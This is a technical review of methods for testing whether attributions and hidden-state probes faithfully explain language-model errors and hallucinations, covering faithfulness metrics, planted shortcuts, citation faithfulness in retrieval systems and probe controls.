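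In *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), a probe uses Qwen3-8B's hidden states to judge each step of the solutions that model writes. The step labels came from DeepSeek-R1, which matched human labels on 95% of a sample from PRM800K. The probe's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.56 on competition problems and 0.67 on grade-school ones, compared with 0.17 and 0.06 for random scores. The best process reward models, which read only the text, reached 0.59 and 0.70. The probe's advantage is that it is much smaller, with under 10 million parameters compared with about 7 billion. But only about 6% of the grade-school steps are wrong, so even a 5% labeling error could greatly affect the grade-school result.

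Models that read the text already did well at locating errors in 2024. On ProcessBench, which combines accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on correct ones into an F1 score, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.88 and a smaller model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 0.57. However, in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B judged whole grade-school solutions at once and accepted 98% of the correct ones, but found the first error in only 46% of the wrong ones. The paper distinguishes the step where an error arises from the step where it becomes visible. In the cosine problem, a reader might notice the mistake only several steps after the minus sign disappeared, when they check the final answer and see that cos 28° is positive while cos 568° is negative.

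## Can an attribution match the human marks and misdescribe the model?

An attribution can highlight exactly the words people marked as wrong even if the model didn't use those words. An accurate attribution can also differ from the marks, as in the earlier example of a model that labels every sentence about a birthplace as false.

Suppose a classifier estimates how likely a sentence is to contain an error. Most training sentences with "reportedly" were false, and the classifier learned only that pattern. It outputs 0.9 for any text with "reportedly" and 0.1 for any other. We give it a false sentence about the Eiffel Tower, "The tower was reportedly designed by Gaudi", and an annotator marks "Gaudi" as the error.

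An accurate attribution would assign the 0.9 entirely to "reportedly". It would score 0 on top-1 accuracy and 0.42 on AUC against the human mark. A method that wrongly assigned the 0.9 entirely to "Gaudi" would score 1 on both.

The wrong explanation could also do more harm, since a reader would think that the classifier checks facts. In reality, the classifier gives only 0.1 to "The tower was designed by Gaudi" and gives 0.9 to the true sentence "The tower was reportedly finished in 1889".

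### The argument against human labels

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A strange explanation might make the judge suspicious, but a convincing one would not, even if it misdescribed the model's reasoning.

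They give two reasons to keep human judgments out of tests of faithfulness. First, people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well, they wouldn't need the explanation. Second, human labels reflect what a model should do, while an explanation should work just as well when the model is wrong.

The first reason seems too strong. Researchers can sometimes build a model whose reasoning they know, like our classifier, and test a method on it before applying the method to other models. The second reason is harder to answer. The mark on "Gaudi" describes the sentence and would be the same for any model, so it can't distinguish our classifier from one that checks facts.

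Showing that an explanation helps people doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a method that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this method because they would trust the model less when the highlights looked odd, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

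### Testing an explanation on the model

ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, uses datasets in which people marked the words that justify each label. Researchers call these marks rationales. ERASER scores a method's agreement with them separately from two measures of how the highlighted words affect the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the definitions:

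comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = s(full text) − s(highlighted words alone)

Here, s is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text. High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency means those words are enough to produce the prediction. If a method scores every word instead of selecting some, ERASER averages each measure over the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

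In our example, these measures reverse the verdict of the human mark:

| Measure | "reportedly" highlighted | "Gaudi" highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy against the human mark | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is better) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sufficiency (low is better) | 0 | 0.8 |

### How human rationales score

Human rationales often do badly on these tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) scored human rationales from six datasets as if an interpretability method had produced them. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models tested, the rationales' comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, the rationales were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

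Some low scores come from incomplete marks. One online comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotator had marked only one. The model still classified the comment as an attack without the marked words, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. Comprehensiveness would also be low if a sentence contained two errors and an attribution highlighted only one.

In other cases, the problem is the measure. For comments without a personal attack, annotators marked nothing. Because the model predicts "no attack" for an empty text, marking nothing looked almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues reverse the scale of sufficiency so that 1 is the best score, and then compare each rationale with an empty text:

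normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency of the rationale − sufficiency of an empty text) / (1 − sufficiency of an empty text)

If an empty text scores 0.97, for example, a rationale that scores 0.98 gets only 0.33.

A few isolated words also look nothing like the texts the model learned from. The model's confidence could therefore drop because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on rationales alone, its accuracy on rationales rose in four of the six datasets, so unfamiliar input probably explains some of the drop.

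The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled, while the human marks stayed the same. Two equally accurate versions of a model can therefore depend on the marked words to different degrees. If they do, a method that describes both versions accurately should agree with the marks more for one version than the other.

### Using a mismatch to diagnose the model

Instead of grading the attribution method, we can treat a mismatch as a possible sign of a problem in the model. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, do this mainly for images. They compare the region a person marked with the region that an attribution method highlights, using three scores:

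- the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area
- the share of the marked region that the method highlighted
- the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the mark

They then combine these scores with whether the model's prediction was right, which gives eight patterns:

| Highlighted region | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the mark | Human aligned | Confuser |
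| Only part of the mark | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The mark and its surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Mostly outside the mark | Sufficient context | Distractor |

For example, one model recognized a snowmobile correctly, but the highlights were on the rider's helmet. This "sufficient context" suggests that the model might miss a snowmobile whose rider has no helmet.

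The researchers also spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist examining a model that classified skin lesions as cancerous or benign. Sorting the images by pattern revealed many correct predictions in which the highlights fell on surrounding skin or on artifacts in the photograph. The artifacts appeared only in images of benign lesions, so they would be useless for diagnosis in a clinic. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how often this happened.

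If we had used the marks to grade the attribution method, these images would have counted against it, even though it may have described a bad model correctly. But Boggust and colleagues point out that their scores inherit any mistakes the attribution method makes. To test the diagnosis, we could add the same artifacts to images of cancerous lesions and see whether the model starts calling them benign.

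A mismatch can also mean that the human mark is incomplete. When the highlights included skin around a lesion, the dermatologist wondered whether the model had detected subtle changes that people miss, since cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. In a separate session with beer reviews, a machine learning researcher used mismatches to find incomplete or incorrect annotations that an earlier analysis of the same data had missed.

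### Planting the cause

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the cause of a prediction. They might add a rare word to most of the false sentences in the training data, so that the model learns to rely on it. They can also train the model to produce a particular output when the input contains a chosen phrase, called a trojan trigger. If tests confirm that the model relies on the planted word or phrase, an accurate attribution should highlight it.

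Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, ran this kind of test on images of handwritten digits. They put a small colored square in the corner of each image. For one model, the color matched the digit throughout training (red for 0, orange for 1, and so on). For the other, the colors were random. They then computed gradients and recorded where the most important pixel fell:

| | Model trained with random colors | Model trained with matching colors |
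|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, matching colors | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy, random colors | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Top pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Top pixel on the square | 0% | 93.7% |

The gradients correctly showed the shortcut. If we had graded them only by how often they pointed to the digit, which is where a person would point, we would have concluded that the method worked fairly well on one model and failed on the other.

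Even here, the researchers know more about what they planted than about what the model learned. A model that used only color would get about 10% right when the colors were random, but this one got 46.1%, so it must have used the digit to some extent. An attribution that gave the digit some credit would therefore not be wrong.

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a task in which the cause of the model's prediction should follow from the question. The model predicts whether a passage contains the answer to a given question. If it correctly predicts that the passage does, the sentence with the answer should be the most important one. The table shows how often each method ranked that sentence first for two models, with token scores added up within each sentence.

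| Method | Question-answering model | Yes-or-no classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91% | 75% |
| Integrated gradients | 86% | 67% |
| LIME, 100 samples | 70% | 58% |
| SHAP, 100 samples | 66% | 55% |
| LIME, 10 samples | 38% | 38% |
| Random order | 25% | 25% |

LIME and SHAP might have done better with more computation. LIME normally uses 5,000 samples, and its results improved a lot when the number of samples rose from 10 to 100.

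Rychener and colleagues consider the objection that this still tests what the model should do. They reply that the question cannot be answered without the sentence containing the answer, and they tested how the models responded. Removing that sentence lowered the average probability of "yes" by 0.70 for the question-answering model and 0.62 for the classifier. Keeping only that sentence lowered it by at most 0.04.

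This is good evidence that the sentence is usually enough for a "yes", but weaker evidence that the models need it. The classifier's probability changed by either 0 or 1, so an average drop of 0.62 means it still output "yes" for about 38% of passages after the answer was gone. In those passages, something else was also enough for a "yes", and an attribution that highlighted it could have been accurate.

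A bigger concern is that planted causes may not resemble natural ones. A colored square is small, separate from the digit and almost perfectly predictive. A real model may combine many weak cues, or use a shortcut that isn't located in any word, such as that errors tend to come late in a sentence. The shortcut can also lie inside the marked region. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes apples only by their color. Its attributions would match a human mark around the apple, but the model would fail on a green apple.

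Planted tests are therefore better at ruling methods out than at approving them. If a method can't find a cause that we know the model relies on, we have little reason to trust it elsewhere. But finding that cause doesn't show that the method would find less obvious ones.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Tests that depend on the model's behavior can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues proved this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity, which checks whether attributions predict how much the model's score changes when the input changes. In their proof, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four parts, which we can think of as words. Removing one word at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity in this case is

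infidelity = average over the words of (attribution − drop when that word is removed)²

They compare three attributions of the same score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the two words with the highest attributions.

| Attributions for words 1 to 4 | Top two words | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
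| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is the best by one measure. The measures conflict because the words interact. Removing word 3 or word 4 alone barely changes the score, but removing both lowers it by 19. An attribution that correctly predicts the effect of removing single words therefore misses the most important pair.

The researchers built this model for the proof, so it shows that such conflicts are possible but not how common they are. Still, similar interactions are easy to imagine in text with errors. For example, if either of two false dates is enough for a classifier to flag a sentence, removing only one leaves the sentence flagged.

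Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until we decide what an explanation is meant to show. Highlighting "Gaudi" could mean that the prediction depends on this word, that the word is enough for the prediction, or that removing it would lower the score by a certain amount. Which meaning matters depends on how the explanation will be used.

They illustrate this with the reasons US lenders must give for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 but have no effect alone, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points evenly between the first two factors, giving each 2. A notice with two reasons would name the missed payment and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the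 score by 4, so the notice would leave out the changes that would help the applicant most.

No single standard can therefore replace the human marks, but they are not as good a test of faithfulness as comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Those three metrics depend on how the model responds to changes in the text, whereas the marks are the same for every model. In the "reportedly" example, the accurate explanation does better on all three than the one that matches the human mark.

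### Correct citations that the model may not have used

Many AI systems retrieve documents, write an answer and cite the documents that support it. People can check whether a cited document supports a statement, but this doesn't tell them whether the model used the document to produce the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model could answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation would be correct, and it would look the same as a citation to a document the model had used.

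To test for this, they gave Command R+, a Cohere model trained to write answers with citations, real user questions to answer from five retrieved documents. They then took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor Penguin", added each one to the end of another document, and had the model answer again. A bare phrase isn't evidence, so adding one shouldn't make the model cite that document.

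The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else. The paper's abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, but that figure applies to documents with a planted phrase, not to the model's ordinary citations.

The result suggests that the model partly chooses citations by matching words, but it doesn't show that the answers came from memory. A document about penguins that ends with "Emperor Penguin" might have influenced the new answer, and the original answer could still have come from the document it cited. To test more directly where an answer came from, Wallat and colleagues propose changing the relevant fact in the cited document. If the document now named Bonn as the capital and the model still answered "Berlin", the answer probably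 came from another source.

### When agreement with people is evidence

If a model makes good predictions for the same reasons as people, an accurate explanation of it should also look plausible, so none of this means that plausible explanations are usually unfaithful. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, argue that faithfulness and plausibility can go together. They compared six attribution methods with word rankings by GPT-4, which stood in for a human expert. GPT-4's rankings correlated with one human researcher's at 0.71 to 0.86.

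Shapley values and LIME did best on measures of faithfulness, but both methods work by removing words, which gives them an advantage on measures that work in a similar way. On two of the datasets, more than 60% of their top four words were also in GPT-4's top four. The texts in those datasets averaged seven to nine words, and two random choices of four words from a seven-word text would overlap by 57% on average, so the overlap is weak evidence of agreement. The full rankings were only weakly correlated.

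The result for the words GPT-4 itself chose is more persuasive. GPT-4 was given each text and its label, but not the inner workings of the models under study. On newsgroup posts, its choices had a comprehensiveness of 0.58 for BERT, compared with 0.22 for integrated gradients and 0.89 for Shapley values. The words a knowledgeable reader would pick therefore did matter to BERT, and a method that found the same words would deserve some credit.

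How much credit depends on how often an inaccurate method would find them too. Suppose we start out thinking that a method is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate. If the model relies on the marked word in 90% of texts, an accurate method should highlight it in about 90% of them. An inaccurate method that favors informative words might do so in 60%. After one match, the probability that the method is accurate is

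0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

If the model relies on the marked word in only 5% of texts, because it mostly uses a shortcut, the same match gives

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6) = 0.08

Agreement with people would then be evidence against the method. For agreement to count in a method's favor, several conditions should hold:

- **The model relies on the marked words.** High accuracy doesn't establish this, since the digit model with the color shortcut was 99.6% accurate. We can test it by correcting the marked words, or removing them, and checking whether the prediction changes.
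- **The marks cover the reasons the model could reasonably use.** Bang and colleagues trained three models to recognize smiles, all with an accuracy of 92% or 93%. The most important pixel was on the mouth in 84% of images for one model, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which more often focused on the nose. With marks only on the mouth, an accurate attribution for the third model would look terrible.
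- **An inaccurate method would usually miss the marks.** A method that has learned from human marks, or that highlights rare words in any text, can match them whatever the model does. In translation, for instance, word similarities from a model that had never learned to score quality matched expert marks almost as well as those from the trained scorer. We should therefore compare each method with a baseline that doesn't use the model under study.
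- **The prediction is right.** Rychener and colleagues tested only passages that the model had correctly identified as containing the answer. If a classifier accepts a false sentence, the human mark shows what it should have noticed, which may have played no part in its decision.

The last condition rules out many of the cases where an explanation would be most useful, since people often use attribution to find out why a model made a mistake.

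## Does a matching probe read the model's own knowledge of its error?

A probe that matches human marks may be reading a model's knowledge of its own error, but most of the evidence so far also fits simpler explanations. Consider the false birthplace in "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." If a probe gives "Ramos Mejia" a high score, there are at least three possible reasons:

- The model's hidden states represent the birthplace as wrong.
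- They represent uncertainty, or the fact that the man's name is unfamiliar. Models make more mistakes about obscure people, so a probe for unfamiliar names would match many of the marks.
- They represent the text in enough detail for a trained probe to judge it. The hidden states of another model that read the same text might then work just as well.

These explanations predict different results in some cases:

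| What the probe reads | Error about a famous person | True statement about an obscure person | Another model's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the error | High score | Low score | Work less well |
| Uncertainty or unfamiliarity | Often a low score | Often a high score | Work if both models lack the same facts |
| The text itself | High score if the reading model has the facts | Low score if the reading model has the facts | Work, and better if that model has more facts |

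### Reading one model's errors in another model

Gupta and Buscaldi also tested the prediction in the last column, using five classifiers, in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, the study that separates the first token of an error from later ones. The simplest classifies each token separately, and the others also use the surrounding tokens. Three of them end in a layer that discourages impossible sequences, such as a later token of an error with no first token before it.

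SmolLM2 and TinyLlama, two small models, wrote answers to questions from a dataset called PsiloQA, and Mistral 7B wrote answers from RAGTruth. The researchers first used each model's own hidden states to find its errors. For TinyLlama, the best F1 for first tokens was 0.34. For the other two, they also tried the hidden states of models that had only read the text. The table gives the best F1 that any of the five classifiers reached:

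| Text by | Hidden states from | First tokens | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | SmolLM2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | Qwen (1.5B) | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | Gemma 4 (E2B) | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mistral (7B) | Mistral | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Mistral (7B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Mistral (7B) | SmolLM2 (1.7B) | 0.27 | 0.46 |

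On SmolLM2's text, all three observers were better than SmolLM2 at finding where errors start, but hardly better at finding the rest of each error. This result doesn't depend entirely on the type of feature. When the researchers used Ogasa and Arase's attention features instead of hidden states, Gemma 2 again beat SmolLM2 at finding the first tokens of errors, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.407 against 0.371.

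Part of the gap may come from the choice of layers, though. Gupta and Buscaldi used the layers where the average hidden states of true and false text differed most. When they later tried one random set of layers, the simplest classifier's F1 on SmolLM2's own states rose from 0.35 to 0.44, above the best result with Qwen. They didn't repeat the observer tests with random layers, so those scores might have risen too.

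The models observing SmolLM2 were also more capable and may simply have encoded more of the right answers. To rule this out, the researchers tested SmolLM2 as an observer of the much larger Mistral. The best area under the precision–recall curve was 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral's own. But SmolLM2's states scored higher on this measure only with the three classifiers that discourage impossible sequences. Mistral's own states had a higher F1 with four of the five classifiers and an equal F1 with the fifth.

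The test contains only 57 first tokens. Judging by the reported recall, the best classifiers found 12 of them with Mistral's states and 11 with SmolLM2's. The researchers ran each test with a single random seed and weighted the rare first tokens differently in the two setups. They call the evidence preliminary.

These 57 are also the only first tokens in the observer tests whose labels come from human marks. For SmolLM2, the labels came from comparing its answers with reference answers, and the paper mentions no human annotators. So the study provides no evidence that the writing model's hidden states have a large advantage, and only weak evidence that an outside model does better. The probes of Obeso and colleagues lost little accuracy on other models' text, which also suggests that the writing model's hidden states have no large advantage.

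### A direction that also controls repetition

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, used only an observer. They gave Gemma 2 models a news article or story, followed by one more sentence. A linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop predicted whether the earlier text supported that sentence. The probe scores whole sentences, so it can't show which word is wrong.

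With the 9B model, F1 was 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news articles but 0.75 on stories whose last sentence contradicts the opening, such as one in which a bald man goes for a haircut. The 27B model reached 0.84 on these stories. If half of them end in a contradiction, flagging every story would give an F1 of 0.67.

The news scores may be too high because a GPT-4.1 model wrote both the supported and the unsupported sentences. The model was told to include a made-up detail in the unsupported sentences and to write "concise" supported ones, so style or length could help tell them apart. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such artifacts may inflate the results. They compared the probe with simple measures such as word overlap, which scored about 15 points lower, but a classifier trained on the full text would have been a harder test. The probe transferred between the two news sets, but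 the same model wrote the sentences for both from the same instructions.

The researchers then tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They took a probe for Gemma 2 2B, scaled its weight vector to length 1, and added a multiple of it to the hidden state at the start of a news summary:

h_new = h + α × w / ‖w‖

They generated 128 summaries for each value of α. GPT-4.1 judged whether each one contained a hallucination, and a text-matching program measured repetition.

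| α | Summaries with a hallucination | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| +60 | 0.86 | Below 0.05 |
| −60 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The direction clearly affects hallucination, but it affects repetition just as strongly. A summary that repeats itself makes fewer new claims that could be wrong. When the researchers ran a similar probe on a million pieces of ordinary text, the lowest scores also consistently went to repeated text, while the highest scores had no clear pattern. The direction may therefore separate new content from repeated content. A high score would then be a useful warning sign in a summary, but a true new statement could also get one.

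### Private knowledge may be unnecessary without being absent

If a probe locates errors as well from another model's hidden states as from the writing model's, it doesn't need information that only the writing model has. The writing model may still have such information, since the other model's states could contain a good substitute for it.

Suppose model B's hidden states reveal perfectly whether B will answer a question correctly, but contain no other information about model A. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, a probe on B's states can predict A's correctness 80% of the time. We might conclude that A has no private knowledge when both models do.

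In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found about this rate of agreement between three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each question to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. Across all questions, a model's own states had no consistent advantage over another model's. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own states were better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still had no advantage on mathematics.

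The advantage is small. It was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC on two of the three factual datasets, and less consistent on the third, when the researchers added a 32B model as a possible observer. Its size is also hard to interpret, because B is right on these questions exactly when A is wrong. Any information in B's states about B's own success therefore pushes a probe toward the wrong prediction about A, which accounts for some of the gap. But this effect requires B's states to contain information specific to B, so the result still supports private knowledge. It doesn't show whether a probe reads that knowledge at a particular false word, because these probes used only the question.

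When a model judges a finished answer, knowing the facts seems to matter more than having written the answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on multiple-choice exam questions. The paper reports that Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, and attributes this to Qwen knowing more of the answers.

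Comparing several answers to the same question removes another alternative explanation, because the question's difficulty and the names in it stay the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies hidden states early in a model's reasoning, before it has stated an answer. These states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Unfamiliar names in the question do not easily explain this result. But the answers contain different reasoning, so the probe could still be picking up differences in the text.

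A more direct test would be to train one probe on an observer's hidden states and another on both the observer's and the writing model's hidden states. If the second probe matched human marks better on new text, the writing model's states would contain something useful that the observer's lack.

### Recall of associations or truth?

A model can get a fact wrong because it knows a lot about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago." Obama and Chicago often appear together in text, so the association that produces true statements about him can also produce this error. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" may instead be guessing because it knows nothing about her.

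To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated. They then trained separate detectors to tell each kind from correct answers. The table shows the AUCs for Llama 3 8B:

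| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views alone predict unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do, so a probe could detect most of these errors just by responding to obscure subjects. Page views and answer probability predict associated errors no better than chance, and the probes do only moderately better.

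A high overall score can hide this weakness because only 16% of Llama's errors in the study were associated with the subject. A single probe with an AUC of 0.69 on those errors and 0.93 on the rest would score about 0.89 overall. The problem is larger for the most popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about, because 29% of the errors on them were associated with the subject.

The researchers also trained the model to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of this kind, but only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors. It declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated questions that had led to associated errors much like those it had answered correctly.

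Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, and not whether its output is true. Their results support this for the kind of error they studied, with some reservations:

- They selected associated errors for relying on the subject as heavily as correct answers do, so some similarity was built in. They acknowledge this for attention, and found the same similarity when they altered the hidden states directly.
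- An AUC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states do contain some information that separates these errors from correct answers.
- The hidden states came from the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues found information about errors at the line break after an answer, which this experiment couldn't have detected.

Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage on factual questions, which is compatible with this view. The advantage started around layers 10 to 15 and grew in later layers, which they consider consistent with the model retrieving facts from memory. A model's private knowledge could therefore be mostly about whether its recall worked.

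### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a specific signal of this kind. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction and each a is that direction's strength, which is zero for most directions. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

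These directions also affect whether the model answers. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost every time. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced them greatly. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name direction.

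They compared these effects with those of ten random directions from the same dictionary, which makes it less likely that just any large disturbance would have produced them. However, the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

This is good evidence that a model can represent whether it recognizes a name and that this representation affects its behavior. But the known-name direction would presumably be active for Barack Obama whether the model writes Honolulu or Chicago as his birthplace. A probe that relied on such directions could match human marks well in biographies of obscure people and still miss errors about famous ones. To check this, researchers could split the marked spans by whether the model recognizes the subject and report the match for each group.

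Ferrando and colleagues also looked for directions whose activation differs between right and wrong answers when the model doesn't decline to answer. The best one in an earlier 2B Gemma model predicted errors before the model began its answer, with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." It seems more likely to represent that something is unknown in general than that a particular answer is false.

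### Controls for what the text already gives away

A basic control measures how much hidden states add to information available without them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this for two tasks. For predicting whether an identifier exists in a fixed database, adding hidden states raised AUC by only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. The identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger, at 0.029 and 0.060. Hidden states by themselves scored higher on the identifier task, even though they added less there, so a probe's high score on its own doesn't measure how much its hidden states contribute.

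Control tasks, the random-label tests mentioned earlier, instead check whether a probe is memorizing labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares how well probes predict real part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, and random labels from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on random labels to 80.6%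 and barely changed accuracy on real labels.

For error marks, a control task would give every "Mejia" in the data the same random label, and likewise every "1941".

Other researchers have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing one label per word makes the task unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. This suggests that the score on random labels depends on the model as well as the probe's capacity.

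A newer version of the control can also catch a probe that relies on a word's position in the sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes that predict which hidden states will lead to a correct answer. One of its controls shuffles the labels only among hidden states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. A probe that used position alone would do equally well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. In the biographies, researchers could shuffle the error marks among words at the same position in a sentence.

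Neither random labels nor shuffled labels can rule out that the probe is detecting unfamiliar names. Both controls break the link between errors and obscure names, so a probe that detects unfamiliar names would still do much better on the real labels than on either control.

### Tests on new kinds of text

A probe that has learned a feature of its training data should do worse on data without that feature. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) identifies the type of task as such a feature in RAGTruth. 86% of Llama 2 7B's descriptions of data contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every description of data and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71, while ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses a model's internal activity, had 0.73 to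 0.75.

The hidden states make this shortcut easy to use. A linear probe could perfectly identify the task of writing descriptions from data in JSON, a structured format. Another linear probe, trained to detect hallucinations, had an AUC of 0.80 on all three tasks together but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task.

When the researchers tested detectors from RAGTruth on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, which is close to chance. The test covered whole responses, so it doesn't show how well localization transfers. The two datasets' different definitions of hallucination could explain some of the drop. Not every transfer fails this badly. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes transferred well between some tasks but not others, and Obeso and colleagues' probes worked on mathematics after training on factual answers.

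Detectors can also transfer to new models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on the attention patterns of several models and applied it to models it had never seen. The detector beat the strongest alternative by up to 0.14 in AUC. The attention heads with the strongest signal are in different places in different models, so the detector ignores their order within a layer. Its success suggests that many models share some attention patterns that accompany errors. This differs from the failed transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD, where the text changed but the model stayed the same.

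### What changing the hidden states can show

Even if changing the hidden states along a probe's direction makes a model more truthful, the probe may not have found where the model represents truth. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives experimental evidence for this. The researchers used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a model fine-tuned from Llama. A simple edit to these heads, based on average activity, made the model's answers to 817 tricky questions more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect.

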